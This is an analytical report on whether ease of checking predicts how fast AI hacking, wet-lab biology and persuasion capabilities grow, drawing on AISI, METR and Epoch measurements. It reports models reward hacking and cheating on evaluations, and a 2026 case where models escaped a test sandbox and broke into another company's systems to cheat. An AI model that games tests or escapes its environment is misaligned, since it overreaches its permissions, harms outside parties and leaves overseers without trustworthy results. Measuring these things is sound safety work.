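# Does ease of checking predict which dangerous AI capabilities grow fastest? Hacking, biology and persuasion compared

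## Why easy checking should speed up AI progress, and what that predicts for misuse

Governments and AI developers worry in particular about three misuses of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants: breaking into computer systems, making dangerous pathogens, and persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Models improve at these skills at different rates. One explanation is verifiability, meaning how quickly, cheaply and reliably one can tell whether an attempt at a task succeeded. Developers now rely heavily on trial and error to train models, which works only where there is a way to tell success from failure.

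Hacking suits this kind of training because a program can confirm within seconds that an attack on software worked. A laboratory experiment may take weeks, and a lasting change in someone's political opinion is hard to detect at all. If this explanation is right, AI should become dangerous at hacking first, and more slowly at laboratory biology and persuasion.

### How models learn from scored attempts

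Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its general knowledge. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a verifier, which can be a program, an experiment or a person, scores each attempt by whether it succeeded. The training algorithm uses these scores, called the reward signal, to adjust the model towards the attempts that scored well. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a software project with a bug. The model edits the code, and the verifier runs the project's tests to see whether they now pass.

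In an older form of this training, people compared pairs of answers, and developers trained a second model, the "reward model", to imitate their preferences and score answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a simple automatic check that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise, and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review of 2025 that Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, called this the major new stage of training to emerge that year.

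*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, gives the procedure in numbers. At each step an early version of the model received 32 questions and made 16 attempts at each. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one; for programming problems, it ran the code against prepared tests. The algorithm then compared each attempt with its siblings:

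advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the successes. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. That is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time.

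DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. One person marking them at one minute each, forty hours a week, would have needed more than forty years. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's progress was patchier where it lacked a good check. Software engineering tests took so long to run that the company did little reinforcement learning in that area, and it reported no great improvement over its previous model. For writing and general helpfulness, it had to rely on reward models, which it used only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage because the model began to exploit them. The US standards agency NIST describes this problem, reward hacking, as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

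In that final stage, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of how often a judge prefers the model's answers, jumped from 62.1 to 87.6, while the AIME score barely moved. So even a noisy reward can raise a score very quickly. The answers may not have improved as much as the score, since DeepSeek trained for roughly what the benchmark measured, a judge's preference.

### Jason Wei's five conditions

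In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this experience into a general rule. He starts from the observation that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to verify. Other tasks run the opposite way: anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Wei's rule is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

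1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Graded reward: solutions can be ranked from better to worse, beyond a bare pass or fail.

People can also make work easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does the same for a program.

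Wei expects the rule to hold because a model learns most when it can make many adjustments, each carrying a lot of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives rough figures for how much information each result carries. A pass-or-fail result conveys at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. The standard formula for a success rate *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which gives about 0.14 bits at 2%. A long task may require a million tokens of work to produce that single result, whereas pre-training provides roughly three bits per token. Graded rewards help, though perhaps by only a few useful bits per attempt.

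These figures also show the limit of Wei's rule, which covers skill that comes from practice. Models absorb facts mainly from text, with no verifier involved. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that having a model check the answers helped more on Sudoku and mathematics problems than on tasks where checking takes the same knowledge as answering. It also confirmed earlier work in which models could improve themselves on Sudoku but not on recalling facts. A model could therefore learn a great deal of biology from books and papers without any laboratory feedback.

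As evidence that easy checking speeds up AI progress, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that benchmarks failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the argument, because we can't tell from a record made up almost entirely of checkable tasks how AI fared on the rest.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, is more informative. It compares time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In software, mathematics and science questions, time horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Time horizons in self-driving doubled about every 20 months, which fits the rule that easily checked skills improve faster. Operating a computer by looking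 at the screen fits less neatly, because time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software but grew at a similar rate. Since a skill can be far behind and still grow fast, a forecast about growth should be tested against growth rates, not current ability. METR warns that each of these benchmarks is noisy on its own.

### Three kinds of misuse against the five conditions

No one has measured Wei's conditions across hacking, biology and persuasion, so the scores below are judgements. "Exploiting software" means writing an exploit, which is code or input that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. "Wet-lab biology" means work in which people handle biological material, rather than work on a computer.

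| Condition | Exploiting software | Wet-lab biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | High: access gained or not | High for most single steps | Medium: a stated opinion can be recorded, real influence is disputed |
| Speed | High: seconds to minutes | Low: days to weeks | Low to medium: days for a survey, months for lasting effects |
| Scale | High: copies of a program are nearly free | Low: needs benches, materials and hands | Medium: needs a new group of people for each test |
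| Low noise | High, unless the model cheats the check | Medium: good plans can fail through poor technique | Low: small effects, and people differ |
| Graded reward | Low to medium: usually pass or fail | Medium: yields and partial steps | Medium to high: agreement on a scale |

Hacking ranks first on four of the five conditions and last on the fifth. That low rank probably matters little because, as Wei notes, averaging pass-or-fail results over many attempts gives a success rate. The table shows no clear order between biology and persuasion.

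The noise in biology comes partly from tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. An experiment may fail because the plan was bad or because the person doing it lacked that skill. In persuasion, the noise comes from differences between readers, since the same message can convince one and annoy another. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally analyzes rewards based on human preferences, a related case. Where people's disagreement is irreducible, the reward for the same answer varies between annotators, with a variance proportional to the disagreement, and no fixed verifier can be right every time.

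*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with checks that can reject an answer but cannot certify one. Software tests have this weakness, since a program that passes may still be wrong in a way that no test covered. Exploits are the reverse, because getting in proves that the attempt worked, while a failed attempt doesn't show that the software is safe. This suits an attacker, who needs only one success, better than it suits a defender.

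Some arithmetic shows how much speed and scale matter. The inputs in the first two rows are all assumptions, and the last row uses DeepSeek's 5.3 million scored attempts as a reference point.

| | Exploiting software | Wet-lab biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one round (assumed) | 1 minute | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Attempts per round (assumed) | 1,000 | 50 experiments | 20 messages, each shown to 1,000 people |
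| Rounds in a year | 525,600 | 13 | 52 |
| Scored attempts in a year | 525.6 million | 650 | 1,040 |
| Time to score 5.3 million attempts | 3.7 days | about 8,200 years | about 5,100 years |

The checks in the persuasion column would require more than a million survey responses a year, because the effect of one message is too small to detect in a small sample. The software column overstates hacking's advantage, since it counts only the time for the check and leaves out the time a model spends on the attempt. If each attempt takes three hours, the yearly total falls to 2.9 million, which is still about 4,500 times the laboratory's. No plausible change to the assumptions closes a gap of that size while the biology remains physical and the audience remains human. A substitute check, such as a computer model of the experiment or a simulated reader, could close it, but its usefulness would depend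 on how closely its results match those from real experiments or readers.

### Applying the idea to misuse

Several authors have applied this argument to hacking. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wrote in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that hacking differs from other high-risk fields because it is entirely digital, with a "tight feedback loop" between training an AI system and using it. Normal operations, experiments and self-play all generate training data. Lohn concluded that AI's earliest and largest effects might be in hacking.

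Boyi Wei (not the Wei who set out the five conditions), Stroebl and colleagues gave the argument its most precise form in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). The Princeton-led group named two things that make hacking suitable for repeated self-improvement. First, hacking has a strong verifier, because an attacker who decrypts a message or reads a restricted database knows at once that the method worked. Second, attacks can bring in billions of dollars, so an attacker can afford a great deal of computing. The group's experiments gave the argument some practical support, raising a model's results on one set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% with eight GPU-hours of computing.

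They also found a limit that is missing from Jason Wei's list, which is that attackers cannot always retry. An attacker who has a copy of a program can attack it, reset it and try again indefinitely. But a live system may lock an account after several wrong passwords or block an address that behaves oddly, and in the group's model an attacker facing such a system gets one attempt. Karpathy, in another passage that Willison (2025) quoted, treats the ability to reset as a separate condition. The security researcher Sean Heelan made the same distinction in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* in January 2026. He called exploit development the "ideal case" for automation because verification is accurate and fast and needs no human, but he was less sure about automating work inside a defended network, where one wrong move can end the operation. For this forecast, hacking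 is therefore more than one domain, and the case for rapid progress is strongest for exploits that an attacker can perfect offline.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), extended the idea to a comparison between domains. Musheno writes that training "disproportionately favors the improvement of skills that are relatively easy to validate", such as coding, and that hacking has consequently moved faster than other threats. He explains the slower domains differently, saying that propaganda needs an audience and access to platforms, and that a pathogen needs materials and physical experiments. These are obstacles to causing harm, and they would remain even if a model learned persuasion or virology overnight.

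### Four testable claims

Put together, these arguments amount to four claims that evidence could contradict.

1. Hacking skill grows faster than skill in wet-lab biology or persuasion. The natural measure is doubling time, the time in which a measured capability doubles. Equal or faster growth in either of the other two, on a comparable measure, would count against the claim.
2. Hacking skill grows as a by-product of general training in coding. If it does, a developer who never sets out to build a hacking model will get one anyway. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a reason for doubt: reinforcement learning tends to produce deep but narrow skill, with less spillover into untrained areas than pre-training gives. A model that codes superbly and hacks poorly would refute the claim.
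3. Outsiders can specialise models for hacking cheaply. They would start from an open-weight model, one whose parameters are published so that anyone can run and retrain it, and let an automatic check do the marking. The claim fails if good results still require a large laboratory's budget, or a supply of expert-written tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single training task at $200 to $2,000, so the supply of tasks is a real cost.
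4. Biology and persuasion lag until their feedback improves. Jason Wei's rule does not exempt physical work. In another version of his post, on the same page as *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, he extends it to finding a better catalyst for a chemical reaction, provided someone builds a way to measure the results quickly and at scale. Rapid progress in either domain without any better check would count against the claim. Rapid progress after a better check arrived would support it.

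### Learning, measurement and harm

Any test of these claims has to distinguish how fast a model learns a skill, how well anyone can measure that skill, and how much real harm results.

Faster learning is easy to confuse with better measurement because both depend on automatic checks. A check that can train a model can also test one, so researchers will have long, detailed records of progress in hacking and thin ones for persuasion, whatever the true rates are. A capability that appears to lag may just be measured less well. This problem particularly affects biology, since the parts that are easy to test are written questions, and science questions were in the fast-growing group in METR's comparison. Scores can mislead even in hacking. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems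 of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The test score was worthless as a measure of the intended task, although the break-in was rather strong evidence of hacking skill.

Test results are even further removed from real-world harm. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that a time horizon of eight hours does not mean AI can automate jobs, partly because METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found AI's hacking skill doubling within months, but still calls its evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact".

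CSIS describes the remaining distance as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the money, materials, expertise and access that actor can use to reach it. AI supplies some of these but not others. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate wet-lab trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on finishing the work. A state laboratory that already has most of what it needs might gain much more from the same model than a novice would.

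How difficult a skill is doesn't determine how much harm it could do, so the skill that grows fastest need not be the most dangerous. Faster growth in hacking also helps defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Lohn examined more than sixty arguments about offence, defence and the character of cyber conflict, and found no single answer to which side AI would help more.

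## The UK AI Security Institute's measurements of how fast hacking skill grows

Testing the forecast that hacking skill grows fastest requires knowing how fast it grows, and AISI, a British government body set up in 2023, has published several estimates. It put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Two models it tested that spring exceeded both trends by so much that its main test could barely measure their skill.

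### From hacking puzzles to a time horizon

The test is AISI's "narrow cyber suite", a collection of "capture-the-flag" tasks. Each task presents a small target system with a weakness and a hidden piece of text, the flag. A model that finds and exploits the weakness can read the flag, and a program checks whether the model submitted the right text. The tasks cover skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

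To turn the results into time horizons, AISI needs to know how long each task takes a human. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains that AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI then uses METR's method, which fits a curve for each model giving its probability of success at every task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses a chosen level. AISI set that level at 80%, which gave a time horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. That figure applies only to tasks that resemble the ones in the suite.

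AISI then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the most capable models at each date, and calculates the doubling time from that curve.

Each model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says this tight budget understates what the models can do. But without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon, and a fixed budget lets it compare old models with new ones.

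### Estimates from November 2025 to May 2026

AISI first published the eight-month doubling time in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The length of hacking tasks that models completed 50% of the time had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the real doubling time may have been shorter. It got the same doubling time for tasks that models completed 80% of the time.

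The February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time uses data starting in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The later starting point may explain some of the apparent acceleration, because it leaves out the slower early years. But the estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn.

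If growth is steady, the time horizon after *t* months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the time horizon at the start and D is the doubling time in months. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, six months of growth gives about 27 minutes if D is 8, and about 39 minutes if D is 4.7. The gap widens quickly after that. Two years of growth would give a little over two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

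Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. The suite has six tasks that should take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires almost five doublings, which would take 23 months at 4.7 months each, or more than three years at eight months each. Six tasks are too few to measure the new time horizon precisely, but a jump this large is hard to attribute to error. The experts would have had to overestimate the length of the long tasks about twelvefold for Mythos Preview's true time horizon to be the 39 minutes that the 4.7-month trend predicted. In May AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

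### Attacks on two simulated networks

Each capture-the-flag task tests particular skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion can involve dozens of steps across many machines. To approximate this, AISI built cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where it can safely test long attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first range, The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The other early range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

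In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap between them as large as 3 versus 6 successes would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower results are better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed that range before.

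AISI leaves the ranges out of its time horizons because it had only two of them. They are still useful because one, The Last Ones, is longer than any task in the narrow suite, where the longest is 12 hours. They also show how much the token budget matters. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million, twelve times the cap in the narrow suite.

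### Lyptus Research and METR

Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, separately measured hacking time horizons using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, from The Decoder, reports that the group found these horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI's measurements also show a faster rate from the later starting date.

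The best models in the Lyptus study, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, had a time horizon of about three hours, at 50% success and two million tokens per task. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus concluded that it was probably still underestimating the rate of progress.

METR's tasks are mostly about software, a broader skill than hacking. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results at the 80% level, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time to 4.0 months.

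So hacking and software engineering skills have been growing at roughly the same pace. We would expect this if hacking skill is a by-product of better coding, but it doesn't show that hacking has any advantage over other kinds of programming. The groups' estimates agree, but they aren't fully independent, because the groups tested many of the same models and all used versions of METR's method.

The studies agree much less about how long the time horizons are. In mid-2025, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks and found that the best models had a 50% time horizon of six minutes. AISI's figure for about the same date and success level was over an hour. Yet Peters found a doubling time of about five months, shorter than AISI's eight. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025),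 warned that time horizons can differ by a large factor depending on the field and on which people set the human times. Doubling times are less sensitive to this, because if a group overestimates the human time for every task by the same factor, all its time horizons are too long by that factor but the doubling time stays the same.

### A faster estimate in July 2026

Around the start of July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* returned to the effect of the token cap, estimating time horizons on the same kind of tasks at several budgets from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at the lowest budget to about four hours at the highest. For the best models at the time, time horizons rose from roughly two hours to 14.

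Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so the growth rate is also higher at larger budgets. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

| Estimate | Skill | Models since | Success level | Doubling time |
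|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, from The Decoder | Hacking | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, from The Decoder | Hacking | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR's data, analysed by AISI | Software | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
| AISI, July 2026, 2.5 million tokens, from The Decoder | Hacking | Mid-2025 | 80% | 2.2 to 3.0 months |
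| AISI, July 2026, 50 million tokens, from The Decoder | Hacking | Mid-2025 | 80% | 1.3 to 1.6 months |

The July figures suggest a faster trend rather than one exceptional model, a question AISI had left open in May. The models that The Decoder lists from AISI's chart don't include Mythos Preview, and even at the old cap their doubling time was about half AISI's February estimate.

The trend still covers only a single year, and The Decoder names only five models. The 14-hour time horizon is partly an extrapolation, because it is longer than the longest task AISI had in May. The two-hour figure for the lower budget is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's results in May, when it solved five of the six longest tasks every time with the same budget. Some of the difference may come from how AISI fitted the curves. As of late October, AISI's blog listed no newer estimate of the doubling time.

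### How reliable the estimates are

AISI has very few long tasks. A model able to solve 80% of eight-hour hacking tasks would have about a one-in-four chance of solving six out of six, so a perfect score on six tasks can't distinguish a good model from a nearly infallible one. METR (2026) had more, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite of 228. Even that was soon too few, and METR treats its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

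AISI also timed only a few people on its six longest tasks. If the experts had misjudged all tasks by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but an error that affects only the long tasks would distort it. For example, if the eight-hour tasks really take four hours and the short ones are timed correctly, the apparent growth from 16 minutes to eight hours includes one doubling too many, about a fifth of the total.

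A task's length is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. In April the first version of Mythos Preview solved AISI's expert-level tasks 73% of the time with up to 50 million tokens each. A few weeks later the newer version solved the six longest tasks every time with a twentieth of that token limit. The newer version was better, but some of the suite's shorter tasks are probably also harder for AI than its longest ones. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

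Most of these problems could push the estimates either way, but the token cap makes the time horizon look shorter than it is. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that about 8% of its hacking tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. The cap also makes growth look slower, because the underestimate is larger for newer models.

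A more basic problem is that the best models now solve nearly every task in the test, so AISI can tell that their time horizons are long, but not how long. Other hacking tests are also becoming too easy. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says his company's AI agents passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He thinks these benchmarks test only the "bare bones fundamentals" and are very far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

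AISI's early ranges have a similar weakness. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model starts with a foothold inside a small network that no one is defending, and it isn't penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore said in April that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It has since built harder ranges with stronger security, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the hardest one in every completed run.

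### Whether automatically scored tasks can test the forecast

All of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks end with a flag that a program can check. The results above leave little doubt that this kind of hacking skill is growing quickly. But they can't show that easy checking is the reason, because the suite contains no hard-to-check hacking tasks for comparison.

AISI's tasks also cover only part of hacking. Many real attacks involve staying unnoticed for months or deciding which of a company's files are worth stealing, and neither has a flag that confirms success. If models improve more slowly at these skills, AISI's doubling times overstate how fast hacking skill as a whole is growing.

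Automatic scoring is fast, but reward hacking can make it unreliable. On 21 July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skill. The way cheating is scored can greatly change the result, as METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show. When METR (2026) counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, the 50% time horizon was about 11 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

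Testing the forecast requires comparing tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are not. METR made one such comparison earlier, across fields, and found that self-driving improved far more slowly than software. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) instead kept the tasks the same and changed how much the model learned about whether it had succeeded.

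The group, most of them at AISI, tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Models could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In half the runs, the feedback on each answer was whether it was right, or a partial score on the medical benchmark, while in the other half it was only a confirmation that the answer had been saved. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, so repeated guesses could help in both conditions.

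On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, letting models answer repeatedly raised the score by 25 percentage points when they were told whether their answers were right, and by 9 when they were not. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, the gains were 16 points with this feedback and 13 without it. Feedback made no significant difference to the success rate on the other three benchmarks. It can therefore help a great deal, but how much depends on the task. AISI always told the models whether they had succeeded in its hacking tests, so there are no hacking results without feedback to compare.

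Those hacking tests do show how much models gain from working longer. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, where another AI model grades medical answers against doctors' criteria, raising the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million improved scores by only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy.

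This fits the forecast, but ease of checking wasn't the only difference between the tests. The models had tools and a live system to work on in the hacking tasks, and neither on HealthBench. The experiments also measured how well finished models use feedback during a test, while the forecast is mainly about how quickly models improve through training.

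## Exploits, discovery and defended networks: where AI hacking is strong and weak

AISI's automatically checked tasks leave out much of real hacking. If easy checking drives progress, models should improve fastest at writing exploits and slowest at stealth and choosing targets. The tests from 2026 largely fit that pattern, although hardly anyone has measured stealth or choosing targets.

### What a program can and cannot check

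A program can easily check an exploit for a known flaw, but it can check only part of the work of finding unknown flaws. A working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real, so a program can use exploits to check a search's precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Measuring recall, the share of all existing flaws that the search found, would require a complete list of flaws, which nobody has for real software.

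Stealth is even harder to judge, because defenders who don't react may have missed the intruder or may be quietly watching. A program can test whether a detection product raises an alarm, but not what a particular company's security staff would notice. The value of a target can take even longer to become clear, since stolen documents might prove useful years later or never.

### Exploits and discovery in Claude Mythos Preview

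Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Even three months is a real jump, but the intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the use of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

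No public benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI could not build a similar index and counted reported flaws instead. Across 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview, the number of severe flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

However, spending rose at the same time, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI's best evidence for this comes from curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it may have had few flaws left to find.

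According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging how serious a flaw was. Epoch AI attributes the drop in false alarms partly to the model's skill with exploits, because it can test whether a suspected flaw is real by attacking it. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Cisco's security chief Anthony Grieco also said the model helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) emphasised how much depends on staff who can direct the models and validate what they find.

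The clearest gain in discovery was therefore in precision, which researchers can check by trying to exploit the reported bugs. The verifiability argument predicts this, but the evidence would look much the same if recall had also improved and nobody could measure it.

### Why a crash is an imperfect reward

In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026), David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd explains why rewarding a model each time it crashes a program is a poor way to train it to find flaws. A crash often points to a flaw, but real programs can contain several. If every crash earns the same reward, the model can keep finding the easiest one.

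Suppose a program has one flaw that a model finds in half its attempts, and four more that it finds in 2% each. If no attempt finds more than one flaw, about 86% of the rewarded attempts will have found the easy flaw. Training will then mostly strengthen a skill the model already has.

Telling the model which flaw to look for would prevent this, but the model would then have much less searching to do. The developer also can't reward only the flaws on an answer key, because the key is usually incomplete. Brumley says that half of the hand-made programs in a hacking contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, contained flaws their designers didn't know about. A model that found one of those flaws would get no reward for a correct answer.

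Brumley's solution is to ask for every flaw in the program. The verifier runs each submission, groups crashes that share a cause, rewards each distinct flaw, and penalises submissions that trigger nothing. Any new flaw is added to the answer key. This rewards a broader search, although the verifier can still measure recall only against known flaws. Brumley says he supplies some companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month, so discovery may not lack good checks for long.

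Triggering a crash is also much easier than building a working exploit. Brumley's team tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Mythos and GPT-5.5 each triggered 39 of the flaws, and the Gemini and Kimi models triggered about half. Mythos gained full control in 30 cases, while Gemini and Kimi never did. Kimi would have scored about half as high as Mythos on a test that counted only crashes. Brumley gave conflicting figures for GPT-5.5. In his talk, he said it gained full control in 68% of cases, but in an article he wrote in May, he said it did so for only two flaws.

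### GPT-6 Astra on real software and devices

*FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, tests finding and exploiting flaws together. It gives a model a real system, such as a phone or a database, and a goal, but no hint about how to reach it. Irregular plants no flaws in the system. It hides a piece of text that the model can obtain only by achieving the goal, so success can be checked reliably without an answer key. Some challenges require finding a new flaw, while others use software with a known one.

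Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and compared it with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the benchmark. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
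| FrontierCyber: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks of many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra's zero on the Elite challenges is only a rough guide to the limit of its ability, because Irregular has to estimate difficulty in advance and its estimates are imprecise. Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol's results barely changed from Easy to Hard.

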